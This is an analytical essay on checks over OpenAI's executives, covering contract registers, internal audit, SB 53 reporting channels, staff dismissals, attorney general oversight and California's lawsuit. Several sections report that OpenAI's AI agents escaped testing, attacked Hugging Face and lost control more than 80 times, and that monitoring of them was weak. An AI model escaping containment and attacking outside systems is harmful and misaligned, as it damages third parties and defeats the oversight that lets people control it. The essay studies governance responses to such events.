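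Both letters relied heavily on the Journal's reporting and arrived during Musk's trial. Wegmann and colleagues note that Comer had supported Musk's work for the Trump administration, and that Musk's critics accuse him and other rivals of trying to turn regulators against OpenAI. The letters are therefore weak evidence of wrongdoing, but their requests for documents are reasonable whatever the motive. The SEC declined to comment. Neither letter appears to have led to public findings by early December 2026.

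OpenAI's planned stock market listing may reveal more. *OpenAI IPO filing exposes US$665bn spending web and Altman conflict risks* (Chang, 2026) reports that the company had filed confidentially with the SEC by the end of June. A public filing would have to describe any transaction above $120,000 in which an executive or director has a material interest, and explain how the company reviews such deals. SEC rules generally exempt an interest that consists only of a board seat or a holding below 10% in the other company. OpenAI would probably have to disclose the Helion agreements, but it could leave out Altman's stake in Cerebras if the stake is as small as the court document indicates.

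## Checks that do not depend on the chief executive

The OpenAI Foundation would learn about executives' personal interests in deals from a stock market filing only after the company had signed them. A mission board that wants this information earlier, without relying on the chief executive, needs other people to collect it. By Adams and Ferreira's reasoning, executives would then also disclose more deals themselves, because the board might find out anyway.

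### What a contract register contains

Most large companies keep a database of signed contracts, mainly so their lawyers can track renewals. A board that holds the company's mission needs a contract register with different fields, and each entry should begin when the two sides first exchange written terms, before they sign.

Suppose the fictional company had kept a register while its chief executive negotiated the $40 billion computing contract. In late March, the day after he signed the letter of intent, the entry might look like this:

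| Field | Entry | Use to the mission board |
|---|---|---|
| Counterparty | The supplier, its parent company and its main owners | Shows what the company already owes the same group |
| Stage | Letter of intent signed; contract due in three weeks | Shows how long the board has to object |
| Value and term | $8 billion a year for five years, even if the servers stand idle | Shows what a delay would cost |
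| Exclusivity | No renting from the supplier's two main rivals | Shows which alternatives would disappear |
| Exit cost | The $400 million deposit; after signature, 70% of all remaining payments | Shows how hard it would be to change course |
| Launch obligations | None in the contract, but the budget assumes a new model every six months | Shows pressure on release dates |
| Personal interests | None declared | Shows whether someone else should negotiate |
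| Rejected offers | Two, including a dearer one that allowed postponed payments | Shows what the staff gave up |

The exit cost is probably the most useful figure. In March the company can still leave by giving up its $400 million deposit. The day after signature, leaving would cost 70% of $40 billion, or $28 billion. Eighteen months later, when the board wants to hold back a model for three months, the company has paid $12 billion and would owe 70% of the remaining $28 billion, or $19.6 billion, to leave. If it keeps the contract and waits, it still pays $2 billion over those three months. A director who reads the entry in March can work this out while leaving still costs only the deposit.

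The company's contract lawyers would make the entries in the register, and the finance team would calculate the exit costs. The register should also cover subsidiaries and any fund that an executive controls on the company's behalf, as Altman controlled the OpenAI Startup Fund. Members of the mission board should be able to read every entry, and the software should keep the old version of any entry that someone changes.

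### How to find what is missing

The lawyers who make the entries work for the chief executive, so someone else has to check that the register is complete. That person has to start with evidence from outside the register and look for the matching entry. An auditor who started with the entries and asked to see the contract for each would miss any contract that nobody had entered.

Payments are the easiest evidence to use. If the $400 million deposit left the company's bank account and the register had no entry for the supplier, a weekly comparison of payments with the register would reveal the gap about two weeks before the contract is due. Legal files can give an earlier warning, since a law firm's bill for 300 hours on a data center lease shows that someone is negotiating one. The auditor can also write to the largest suppliers, customers and investors once a year and ask them to list everything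 the company has promised them. Financial auditors already use letters like these to confirm debts.

A company's commitments sometimes appear in the other party's public filings. *Anthropic's S-1* (Smalera, 2026) notes that a reported contract for Anthropic to pay xAI $1.25 billion a month for computing became public through a filing by SpaceX, which owns xAI. Anthropic's own filing was still confidential at the time, and its directors may have known about the contract all along. But a mission board's staff could easily read the filings of the company's suppliers and compare them with the register.

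A register is most likely to miss informal promises. The texts in which Altman and Nadella discussed when OpenAI would start charging for ChatGPT involved no payment, signature or legal bill. Unless Altman had entered the date in the register himself, the board could have learned it only from Microsoft or from the employees working toward it.

### Internal audit

At most large listed companies, the person who runs these comparisons would belong to *internal audit*, a team that checks how well the company manages its risks and reports to the board instead of to executives. *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (Schuett, 2023) argues for such a team, starting from the fact that part-time directors depend on executives for information. A chief risk officer can tell the board how large a risk is. The head of internal audit then tells the board how far to trust that assessment,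 which may be unreliable if, for example, the company chose its tests badly.

Schuett says it is hard to tell what internal audit would have changed in the 2023 crisis at OpenAI. It would probably have helped with the disputed safety reviews, because an auditor could have compared Altman's statement about the three GPT-4 enhancements with the Deployment Safety Board's records. It might not have helped with the launch of ChatGPT. Auditors choose what to examine according to risk, and few people at the company thought that launch was risky.

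*How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) divides the work into audits of the models, of the systems around them (such as access controls and monitoring) and of governance. A governance audit checks whether the right people made each decision with the right information. It is the cheapest kind because it relies mostly on interviews and documents, but it can give false assurance. Before its 2017 data breach, the credit bureau Equifax had risk registers and written procedures for handling incidents, yet it failed to fix known weaknesses that attackers then used. A mission board that reads only governance audits could similarly believe that a safety test is being run when it exists only on paper.

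Audits are also slow. Companies typically review even high-risk areas once a year, and Gomez and colleagues say a rapid review of an unexpected problem takes six to eight weeks. In the fictional example, the contract comes only three weeks after the letter of intent. Internal audit is therefore better at testing whether the register works than at judging a particular deal before it is signed.

Schuett found no public sign that any leading AI developer had an internal audit function. In December 2025 Gomez and colleagues still found that outside checks on these companies consisted mostly of security certificates and tests of particular model abilities, and they found little evidence that anyone examined governance as a whole. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which many developers have signed, requires companies to make someone responsible for assessing how they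 manage severe risks and to report the results to the board or an equivalent body. Companies can choose who does the assessment. The New York Stock Exchange requires its listed companies to have an internal audit function, but Nasdaq, where Anthropic applied to list its shares, does not.

### Who hires, pays and dismisses the checkers

Schuett warns that senior managers often find informal ways to influence auditors who are supposed to be independent. Pay can give them this influence. Suppose the fictional company's head of internal audit has a salary of $300,000 and a $3 million share grant, which she receives in equal parts over four years. After one year, she discovers the unrecorded $400 million deposit. If the chief executive can dismiss her, she could lose the remaining $2.25 million. If telling the board carried even a 20% chance of dismissal, it would cost her $450,000 on average,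 more than a year's salary.

An auditor has much less to lose by challenging the chief executive if only a committee of outside directors can hire, pay or dismiss her. The committee should also set her budget, because a chief executive who can't fire her could still leave her with too few staff to review the company's contracts. Paying her in cash rather than shares would also help, since shares would give her a reason to want a profitable model released on time.

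The company's top lawyer is harder to separate from the chief executive. Under American rules of legal ethics, the lawyer's client is the company. A lawyer who knows that an officer is breaking the law in a way likely to harm the company substantially generally has to report it to someone more senior, and if necessary to the board. But the rule doesn't cover a lawful contract that makes a safety delay expensive, and the lawyer also needs the chief executive's trust to give useful advice. A mission board could let the lawyer keep advising the chief executive and have a separate head of compliance report to outside directors, meeting with them regularly without executives present.

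These arrangements don't settle which board the people doing the checking report to. At OpenAI, the Audit & Risk Committee belongs to the PBC, so if an auditor reported to it, the Foundation would learn of the findings mainly through Kolter and the directors who sit on both boards. The PBC could write into its Corporate Governance Guidelines that the Foundation receives every audit report and must approve the auditor's dismissal. The PBC would then need the Foundation's approval to withdraw those rights.

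Gomez and colleagues favor an internal head of audit, because an outside firm may never learn how the company really works. The head of audit would bring in outside specialists, because few people know both AI and auditing. They also say that auditors from a technical team need a waiting period before they examine controls they helped design.

### What SB 53 requires

Audits depend on someone choosing to look in the right place, and employees often know where that is. SB 53, a 2025 California law on advanced AI, requires the largest developers to give certain employees a way to report dangers anonymously. According to the text on FindLaw, the company must give the person who made the report a monthly update on its investigation and what it has done in response. It must also share the reports and its responses with officers and directors at least once a quarter, except with an officer or director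 whom the report accuses of wrongdoing.

The quarterly rule gives directors a source of information that the chief executive can't legally cut off, but the information can arrive late. If an employee reports a skipped safety test on 2 April, directors might not see the report until the end of June. The exception for accused people is also narrow. If the report accuses the head of research, the chief executive still receives it and may be able to guess who wrote it.

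LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* describes who can use the channel and for what. Employees responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents can report a catastrophic risk. The law defines this as a risk that a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or destroy more than $1 billion of property. The risk must also involve a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, a serious crime that the AI commits without meaningful human oversight, or the loss of control over a model. Other employees can most likely use the channel to report violations of the law, including a company's failure to follow its own published safety framework. The protections don't cover contractors, even though AI companies often hire them to test models for dangers.

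A finance employee who noticed the payment terms in the $40 billion contract would have nothing to report under SB 53, since an expensive lease is neither illegal nor a catastrophic risk. The law mentions only the developer's own officers and directors as recipients of the quarterly reports. Kolter could probably claim the reports under paragraph 10 of the MOU, which gives him the safety information that the PBC's board receives. Anthropic's trustees would have to get them from the company's directors or by agreement.

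The other weakness is the protection against retaliation. The state's fine is at most $10,000 per violation, which is negligible for a company with billions in revenue. Employees can also sue. If they show that a protected report contributed to their dismissal, the company has to prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. But LawAI points out that an employee needs only good faith to use the anonymous channel, while protection against retaliation also requires reasonable cause to believe that the danger or violation is real. Someone with an honest but poorly supported worry could be unprotected if the company learned who they were.

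A mission board can ask for a broader reporting channel than the law requires. Contractors and staff in finance and sales could use it to report the kinds of commitment that belong in the register, and every report could go to someone who works for the mission board.

### The warnings that executives set aside

Two OpenAI employees emailed top executives to say they were worried that the company wasn't properly monitoring its newest models during testing, according to The New York Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026). Executives answered that the tests had to move as fast as possible so that the models could come out on time. The two employees said the company added no security measures afterward. Months after the warning, in July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents broke out of a test and attacked the AI-sharing platform Hugging Face. Better monitoring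 might not have prevented the attack, but in this case a planned release date outweighed a safety concern.

According to a Chinese summary of the newspaper's report, 杨 (2026), *消息称 AI 失控前 OpenAI 已接到员工警告，但高层选择无视*, a spokesman said that OpenAI takes every safety report seriously and has internal channels for them, but needs to improve faster. Employees also said that Brockman and the head of information security made most of the daily security decisions, and that Altman was not deeply involved. A board that relied on Altman to pass on such warnings might therefore not have heard about them, even if he had told it everything he knew.

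Nothing published shows that these emails reached either of OpenAI's boards, but earlier complaints did reach the directors. Five people told Reuters, for *OpenAI Employees Warned About Operational Security Lapses For Years* (2026), that staff had begun raising security concerns before ChatGPT's launch in 2022 and had taken them to top leaders and the board. Some came away believing that management cared more about keeping up with competitors. The directors may therefore have known about the general complaint without hearing this particular warning. SB 53's quarterly rule wouldn't have ensured that they heard it, because it covers reports made through the official channel, not emails to executives.

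### The October dismissals

In early October 2026, news broke that OpenAI had dismissed three members of its safety staff, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Korbak had been the technical contact for METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. OpenAI had asked METR to investigate the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI said the three had broken clear policies on handling sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", as Chan (2026) reports in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*.

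The three describe their dismissals differently. In Forlini (2026), *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, Korbak says OpenAI told him the reason was how he had communicated with METR, which he considered his job. Wang says the company accused her of accessing an executive's email. She says OpenAI had given her that access for recruiting, and its technical staff never acted on her request to remove it. Balesni believes that the company fired them for putting safety ahead of its short-term interests. OpenAI told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct, and did not link the dismissals to METR or the attack.

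In *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*, Constantin (2026) describes a letter in which twenty Democratic members of Congress wrote that OpenAI had reportedly checked the employees' personal phones and found disappearing messages turned on in their chats with Ryan Greenblatt, then a researcher at the safety organization Redwood Research. The three employees say they never gave confidential information to anyone outside the company. The lawmakers asked what the three had shared and why it justified dismissal. They also noted that OpenAI's 31 August reply to an earlier letter had left out the two employees' warnings about monitoring.

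OpenAI may have been right to dismiss them. An AI developer has to protect its secrets, and raising safety concerns shouldn't excuse someone from rules that apply to everyone. But the company hasn't published its evidence, so outsiders can't tell whether it would have treated other employees the same way.

The matter reached the mission board at least afterward, when the three published an open letter on 8 October, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, addressed to the SSC, among others. They wrote that their dismissals had made former colleagues afraid to speak. It is not publicly known whether the SSC knew about the dismissals beforehand, and it does not appear to have replied publicly. The SSC could ask to see the evidence and compare the case with how the company treated people who broke the same rules but had raised no concerns. The Foundation could also require notice before the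 company dismisses anyone in safety, audit or compliance, with a short delay so that an independent person can check the reasons.

### What outside investigators need

When employees and executives disagree this sharply, a board may want someone from outside to establish the facts. An outsider has no job at the company to protect, but can see only what the company provides. When METR reviewed an Anthropic report on the risk of its models sabotaging work, it relied mainly on the company's answers to a detailed set of assumptions rather than on inspecting the sensitive evidence, according to Gomez and colleagues. This protected secrets but would have made it hard for METR to discover a wrong answer. The three former OpenAI employees feared that the company would use their dismissals to end METR's work or narrow its access.

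A mission board investigating executives needs more evidence than their own answers. It should choose the investigators, set their questions in writing and pay them from a budget that the chief executive doesn't control. The investigators need original documents, including business messages on personal phones, and private interviews with staff who know that the company can't punish them for taking part. They also need to give the full report to every member of the mission board without letting executives edit it first.

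WilmerHale's review of Altman's dismissal met some of these conditions, since the directors who hired the firm had not been involved in the dismissal. But OpenAI never published the full report. A board can publish a finding on each main allegation without revealing names or trade secrets.

### Signed certifications

Investigations are expensive and usually begin after something has gone wrong. Having executives sign a statement every quarter is a cheaper, routine check. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act requires the chief executive and finance chief of a listed American company to certify its financial reports. They must also confirm that they have told the auditors and the board's audit committee about serious weaknesses in financial controls and any fraud involving managers. An executive who willfully certifies a false report can face up to 20 years in prison. But these requirements cover financial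 reporting, not promises about safety.

A mission board could require its own version by contract. Each quarter, the heads of finance, sales, computing and safety might sign that the register contains every commitment they know of, and that they know of no release made without a required review. The chief executive would sign last. The people with firsthand knowledge have to sign for themselves, because a chief executive can pass on a mistake without knowing it. In the dispute over GPT-4 Turbo, for example, a signed note from Jason Kwon would have shown what OpenAI's lawyers had advised.

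A certificate is of little use if the signers have no time to check their departments' records or the board never tests what they sign. Internal audit could pick ten statements each quarter and trace them to the underlying documents. A false certificate should also have consequences, such as dismissal and the loss of unpaid bonuses or shares. Altman holds no OpenAI shares directly, so the board would have to rely mainly on the threat of dismissal in his case. Certificates don't stop an executive who is willing to lie in writing, but they make it much harder for executives to claim later that nobody asked them.

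### Cost, leaks, delay and missing records

The direct cost of these checks is small for a company that signs contracts worth billions of dollars. Ten people at $500,000 each would cost the fictional company $5 million a year, or about 0.06% of its yearly payment under the computing contract. The larger burden is the time engineers and safety staff must spend answering auditors' questions. Gomez and colleagues therefore suggest saving frequent audits for the fastest-changing areas and for the period after a serious incident.

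Leaks are a stronger objection. In October 2026 OpenAI disclosed that it had found a recording device in an executive conference room, so someone clearly wants its secrets. A register of prices and exit costs would be valuable to competitors, and mission board members often have other jobs. To reduce the risk, the company can let them read entries only on its own computers, record who opens what, and hide technical details irrelevant to the commitment. Withholding the register from the mission board altogether would also reduce the risk, but the board would then depend on executives again.

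A register shouldn't slow deals much, because it gives nobody a veto and staff can fill in an entry from the draft contract. Audits can slow a release. OpenAI spent six months on safety work for GPT-4, and Schuett thinks an audit of that work might have found flaws and delayed the release by weeks or months. He argues that such delays can also benefit the developer, and cites the $100 billion of market value that Google's parent company lost after the Bard chatbot made mistakes in a demonstration. The example shows that a rushed release can be expensive, but it is weaker evidence for the value of auditing, because an internal audit might not have caught those mistakes.

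The hardest problem is that executives who expect an audit may write less down. They already have reasons to be careful, since Musk's lawyers built much of their case on old texts and emails. Employees also write less when they fear the company, as staff did when they avoided the chat channel about Helion. A mission board can reduce the incentive by asking for the terms of a deal and not for everyone's private opinions about it. It can also ban disappearing messages in negotiations with outsiders. Executives can't avoid written records altogether, because a supplier that expects $40 billion will want a signed contract and will have its own copy even if the company deletes its records. A spoken assurance about a release date leaves no such record, so the board would still have to ask the partner what it had heard.

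## What state attorneys general can find out and require

A state attorney general, the state's chief legal officer, can demand documents from the company, its business partners and the mission board, and can ask a court to enforce the demand. The board can ask a partner what executives promised, but can't make the partner answer. Voters elect the attorney general in most states, including California and Delaware.

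### Why charities answer to the state

A charity has no stockholders to sue its directors, and the people it exists to help are usually too many or too scattered to act. English law left their protection to the Crown's attorney, and American states gave the same role to their attorneys general. According to Delaware News, Delaware's attorney general represents the beneficiaries of OpenAI's nonprofit, who are "all of humanity". California's attorney general has a similar role because the nonprofit holds assets there.

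Suppose the mission board in the fictional example agrees to give up control of the company in return for $10 billion of its shares. In many states, it would first have to notify the attorney general. She could demand the board's papers and emails, and hire her own financial adviser to check the price. If the adviser thought control was worth $15 billion, she could reject the deal unless the charity received more shares or kept certain rights. She could also ask a court to block the deal or, if it had already closed, to undo it, remove directors or make them repay losses.

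An attorney general has the most power where a deal can't close without her approval. California requires the attorney general's written consent before a nonprofit hospital changes hands. Most other California charities only have to give her 20 days' notice before they dispose of substantially all their assets outside the ordinary course of business. If she objects, she has to persuade a judge to stop the deal, though threatening to sue may be enough, because buyers and lenders dislike uncertainty.

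Few offices can do this often. A 2016 survey by Columbia Law School and the Urban Institute counted the equivalent of about 355 full-time staff overseeing charities nationwide.

### Four sales that outsiders reviewed

In 1999 the board of Manhattan Eye, Ear and Throat Hospital agreed to sell its buildings to a cancer hospital and a property developer for $41 million. It planned to close the hospital and spend the money on clinics in poorer neighborhoods. New York law required a judge to find that the terms were fair and that the sale would promote the charity's purposes, and the attorney general, Eliot Spitzer, opposed the sale. The directors knew how much the buildings would sell for, but they had done too little to find out whether the hospital could survive with a partner. The judge found that they had decided to sell first and worked out a new purpose afterward. He refused to approve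 the sale, and the hospital later joined Lenox Hill Hospital and stayed open.

The trustees of the Hershey Trust were better informed. The trust supports a school for poor children, and in 2002 it controlled about 77% of the votes in the chocolate company Hershey Foods. The trustees wanted to diversify the trust's investments, and the chewing-gum maker Wrigley offered $12.5 billion for the company. Pennsylvania's attorney general, Mike Fisher, who was running for governor, went to court because a sale could eliminate jobs in the town of Hershey. He uncovered no serious flaw in the price, but a judge temporarily blocked the sale, and the trustees voted 10 to 7 to abandon it.

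Jonathan Klick and Robert Sitkoff later estimated from Hershey's share price that blocking the sale destroyed about $2.7 billion of stockholders' wealth, including roughly $850 million that belonged to the trust. Share prices don't measure the harm to a town that loses its main employer, but the trust existed for the school's children. Fisher arguably protected his state's voters at the expense of the charity's beneficiaries.

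CareFirst, a nonprofit health insurer based in Maryland, wanted to become a for-profit company and sell itself to WellPoint for $1.3 billion, a price later raised to $1.37 billion. Maryland's insurance commissioner, Steven Larsen, had to approve the sale. After more than a year of hearings and expert reports, he rejected it in March 2003. He found that the price was too low and that the directors hadn't properly considered CareFirst's nonprofit mission. The directors had relied heavily on executives who stood to receive tens of millions of dollars in bonuses if the sale went through. Legislators then passed a law that changed the board's membership.

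In the fourth case, the attorney general had no direct authority over the seller. In November 2019 the Internet Society, a nonprofit based in Virginia, agreed to sell the registry that runs the .org internet domain to an investment firm, Ethos Capital, for $1.135 billion. The sale needed the consent of ICANN, which coordinates internet addresses and is a California charity. California's attorney general, Xavier Becerra, demanded documents from ICANN and in April 2020 urged it to refuse. By then, ICANN had already learned through its own questions that the registry would take on $360 million of debt. Ethos was also reluctant to identify all its investors. ICANN's board refused consent two weeks after Becerra's letter, and the registry remained a nonprofit.

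The sellers in New York and Maryland, and Ethos in the .org case, had to answer questions because they needed approval. But each of the four reviews began with a proposed sale, and an agreement to buy $40 billion of computing would not have started any of them.

### How OpenAI's plan changed

OpenAI's first restructuring plan was much closer to the older cases, because the nonprofit would have given up control of a business. The new PBC would have run OpenAI, while the nonprofit would have held shares in the PBC and funded charitable work in fields such as health care and education. Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, opened a review on 9 October 2024 in response to news of the plan. The Markup (2025) reported in January that California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, had asked how OpenAI would transfer assets out of the nonprofit.

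In April 2025 a group of lawyers, AI researchers, nonprofit leaders and former OpenAI employees asked both attorneys general to stop the plan. Their open letter, *Not for Private Gain* (2025), starts from the nonprofit's legal purpose of ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity. Building AGI is only one way to pursue that purpose, so a plan that helped OpenAI build AGI faster would not necessarily serve it. The letter argues that no amount of money could advance the purpose as much as control of a leading AI company, so giving up that control, even for a fair price, would exceed the nonprofit's legal powers.

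The letter also warned the attorneys general that they would lose power. They can enforce the duties of a charity's directors, but under the first plan those directors would no longer have controlled how OpenAI developed its technology. Stockholders could have sued the PBC's directors for neglecting profit, but the public would have had no such right.

On 5 May 2025 OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would keep control after all. Ten days later, OpenAI (2025) told Bonta in a letter that it was complying with the law and that many of its critics' arguments did not hold up against a fair account of the facts. Obsolete's *The End of OpenAI's Nonprofit Era* reports that the letter also said many potential investors had declined to invest because of the nonprofit structure. Their reluctance is a serious argument for change, since a nonprofit that can't pay for computing can't do advanced research.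 It is a weaker argument for removing the nonprofit's control, because OpenAI had already raised billions of dollars with that control in place.

The attorneys general used the review to raise other concerns. In September 2025 they met with OpenAI and wrote to its board about harmful chatbot conversations with children and reports linking such conversations to suicides. In the letter, they reminded the directors that the recapitalization was "subject to review" (Singer, Stempson and colleagues, 2025). OpenAI needed an answer from both offices, so the directors could hardly ignore the letter.

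The letter *Not for Private Gain* listed six safeguards that the first plan put at risk. The plan that the attorneys general accepted in October kept some of them:

| Safeguard | First plan, according to the letter | Accepted plan |
|---|---|---|
| The mission comes before profit | Lost | Kept for safety and security issues only |
| Attorneys general can enforce a duty to the public | Lost | Kept for the Foundation's directors |
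| Investors' profits are capped | Reportedly lost | Lost |
| Most directors are independent | Unknown | Kept, but the PBC's board decides who is independent |
| AGI belongs to the nonprofit | Lost by default | Not in the MOU, which gives the Foundation access to research and models |
| OpenAI will stop competing with a safer project that is close to AGI, and help it | Unknown | The PBC must publish the OpenAI Charter, which contains this promise |

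People who had opposed the plan disagreed about how much they had won. Page Hedley, a former OpenAI employee who helped organize the letter, welcomed the safety rules but told Obsolete that nearly identical boards weakened the Foundation's power to remove directors. Todor Markov, another former employee, thought the outcome was better than he had expected. He pointed out that the attorneys general could still enforce the Foundation directors' duty to the mission. To do that, they would first need to know what the directors had neglected.

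### What the profit caps were worth

Jennings hired an independent financial adviser, Moelis & Company, to analyze the deal. The hardest thing to value was the nonprofit's right to all profits above the investors' caps, because it depended on how much OpenAI would turn out to be worth. As a simplified example, suppose the old structure owed investors and employees up to $1 trillion and left everything above that to the nonprofit. If OpenAI turned out to be worth $500 billion, the nonprofit would get nothing under the caps, but a 26% stake would be worth $130 billion. If OpenAI was worth $10 trillion, the nonprofit would get $9 trillion under the caps, compared with $2.6 trillion from the stake. The nonprofit would get the same amount either way if OpenAI was worth about $1.35 trillion.

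A valuer's answer therefore depends heavily on how likely OpenAI is to become the most valuable company in history. The Foundation will also receive additional shares if the company's value grows more than tenfold within 15 years, though OpenAI hasn't said how many. Obsolete argues that investors would have had no reason to fight to remove caps they never expected to reach. That suggests the caps had real value, but it doesn't show how much.

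Mowshowitz, who also analyzed Anthropic's listing documents, goes further and calls the restructuring the greatest theft in human history. He thinks the nonprofit's control alone should have entitled it to 20% to 40% of the PBC, before counting the lost profits. His point about control would have been stronger against the first plan, because under the final plan the Foundation kept the right to choose the PBC's directors.

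Politics may also have influenced the result. Legal experts told Obsolete that the law allowed the restructuring only if OpenAI proved that the change would advance the mission. OpenAI executives had suggested to The Wall Street Journal that the company might leave California if it didn't get its way, though Altman said he had told Bonta it would not make that threat. *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI's Recapitalization Plan* (2025) lists OpenAI's promise to stay in the state among the concessions Bonta had won. His critics could compare this promise with Fisher's defense of the town of Hershey, since keeping jobs in California does little for humanity in general.

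### Reports, meetings and notice

California Attorney General Bonta negotiated continuing rights as well as a one-time approval. Paragraphs 17 to 20 of his memorandum of understanding with OpenAI set out most of what the company must tell his office from then on.

Paragraph 17 requires the PBC to publish a report on its progress toward the mission at least once a year. It doesn't require the report to include specific figures, such as how much computing the company has promised to buy or how many releases it has delayed. Executives could comply with a truthful account of useful products that doesn't mention new contracts.

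Under paragraph 18, members of the Foundation board's Mission & Strategy Committee must be available to meet Bonta's office twice a year, and senior people from the PBC must be available every quarter, and more often if needed. OpenAI works with the office on the agenda and must provide timely information about its operations. The office can therefore speak to the mission board and to executives separately and compare their answers. For example, it could learn from executives about a twenty-year lease that the Foundation's directors hadn't heard of, but its lawyers would have to know enough to ask about leases.

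Paragraph 19 requires the Foundation to give 21 days' written notice before it consents to any of these changes:

- a change of control of the PBC
- a change to the PBC's mission
- a charter amendment that removes the Foundation's sole right to appoint directors or otherwise materially reduces the rights of its Class N stock
- a move of either headquarters out of California

Paragraph 20 requires this notice to contain all the material facts. An incomplete notice doesn't count as filed, so it doesn't start the 21 days. The office can ask for more information and hire outside experts at the Foundation's expense.

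Three weeks is still short. Jennings's review of the recapitalization took more than a year, and Bonta said his investigation had taken a year and a half. OpenAI gave formal notice only on 10 and 13 October 2025, about two weeks before the MOU, but by then both offices knew the plan well. If a new proposal arrived without warning, the office might need much of the 21 days to hire an expert and read the documents.

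### Deals that trigger no notice

Paragraph 19 covers decisions about who controls OpenAI, what its mission is and where it has its headquarters. Most commercial deals change none of these when executives sign them:

| Deal | 21 days' notice? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A merger that gives new owners control of the PBC | Yes | It is a change of control |
| A $300 billion cloud contract | No | Control stays the same |
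| A ten-year exclusive license for one model | No | Control stays the same |
| A military contract | No | Control stays the same |
| A loan secured on the company's data centers | No | A lender could seize assets later, but only after a default |
| The sale of a large division | Not usually | The Foundation may have to approve it under paragraph 7, but control of the PBC stays the same |
| An investor's right to veto new models | Not usually | Notice would be needed only if the right came through a charter amendment that materially weakened the Class N stock |

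The Foundation and the attorney general therefore lack advance notice of many of the same deals. If executives signed a cloud contract without telling the Foundation, Bonta's office would not learn of it through paragraph 19 either.

The MOU could have required notice of every computing contract above a certain value, but that might have caused more trouble than it prevented. OpenAI announced several very large deals in the autumn of 2025 alone, and a state office has little experience judging whether an AI developer needs another data center. Some suppliers wouldn't hold a price for three weeks, and an attorney general facing an election might favor a data center in his own state.

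A confidential extract from a contract register, delivered before each quarterly meeting, would be easier to justify. The attorney general would have no veto, but the office could ask the Foundation's directors when they learned of each commitment. The office would have to judge the extract without experts paid by the Foundation, which has to pay them only for reviewing the changes listed in paragraph 19.

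### What happens if OpenAI left something out

Under paragraph 22, Bonta's decision not to object depended on OpenAI having left no material fact out of the information it supplied, and on there having been no material change that would have required OpenAI to update that information. In paragraph 28, Bonta said that he was relying solely on this information and on OpenAI's promises in the MOU, and that he reserved all his rights.

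Suppose Bonta later discovered that OpenAI had withheld a side agreement giving an investor a say over model releases. He could argue that the condition had failed and that he was free to object. By then, investors and employees would have held their new shares for months or years, and some might have sold them. A court would probably be reluctant to reverse the whole recapitalization and might order a narrower remedy, such as cancelling the side agreement. Bonta would also have to discover the agreement, and the people most likely to know about it would be those who had withheld it.

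Private lawsuits can help with that. During Musk's trial in May 2026, EyesOnOpenAI (2026), a coalition of more than 50 labor, philanthropic and civic organizations, asked Bonta to revisit the agreement in light of the new evidence. Much of that evidence concerned events before the recapitalization. Bonta could have asked for it during his review, so its appearance at trial doesn't show that OpenAI withheld it from him. To decide whether paragraph 22 had been breached, he would have to compare the trial exhibits with what OpenAI gave his office, and only he and OpenAI can make that comparison.

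### California's lawsuit

Bonta eventually opened a formal investigation into OpenAI over something else, the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face. He said his office had been "engaged with this incident since the start", according to Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), which relays a POLITICO report. At the end of September, his office served a subpoena, a legally enforceable demand for evidence, as the California Attorney General's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) records.

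On 16 November he sued both the Foundation and the PBC in San Francisco. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* relies on two state laws:

- The Unfair Competition Law prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. Bonta alleges that OpenAI misled the public by promising strict controls and constant monitoring that it didn't have. According to Headwaters Wire's *California sues OpenAI, alleging its AI agents escaped testing and attacked websites* (2026), the complaint says OpenAI also failed to set up the monitoring described in its own Preparedness Framework.
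- The law of public nuisance covers conduct that interferes with rights shared by a community. Bonta alleges that unsafe testing endangers anyone who relies on a computer connected to the internet.

He could have brought either claim against an ordinary company with no charity above it. One advantage of consumer law is that he doesn't have to prove that any director neglected a duty to the mission. Other states can use similar laws. At least eight were already suing OpenAI over harm to ChatGPT's users, as Boone reports in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (2026).

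The financial penalties may be small. Bonta asks for $2,500 per violation from each defendant. If a court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by the Foundation and one by the PBC, the total would be $400,000. If it counted every misled customer instead, the total would be far larger. Bonta also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged violations, and he is seeking court orders that would change how it tests models.

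Bonta claims that OpenAI "thwarted" his investigation. OpenAI told his office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, but allegedly refused to give details of all the incidents. According to the complaint, it answered his subpoenas with "just a smattering of publicly available information", blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that OpenAI had publicly disclosed only 27 incidents. If both counts use the same definition, the public did not know about at least 53 others.

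OpenAI replied that the lawsuit appeared to single it out for a problem that every major AI developer had identified. A spokesperson said the company had engaged constructively with Bonta's office and would continue to do so. OpenAI had published a technical report, commissioned an independent one and notified affected organizations, according to a statement quoted by Smalley (2026) in *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*. These steps are evidence of openness, but they don't address the claim about the subpoenas.

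No court has ruled on whether OpenAI obstructed the investigation. Bonta sued 47 days after serving the September subpoena, and companies often negotiate longer than that about what they must produce. OpenAI may also have had good reasons for some redactions, since a detailed account of an attack can help someone repeat it. That risk is a better reason to limit publication than to withhold details from a state investigator, who can agree to keep them confidential.

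### What meetings could have revealed

When the agents attacked Hugging Face, the MOU had been in force for almost nine months, long enough for two or three quarterly meetings. Whether those meetings took place, and what they covered, is not public. Even frequent meetings might not have warned Bonta's office, because OpenAI says it didn't know it had lost control until Hugging Face told it about the attack days later. The complaint alleges that OpenAI had missed or ignored earlier signs. Executives who missed them couldn't have reported them at a meeting, but a regulator who asked for the monitoring records might have found them.

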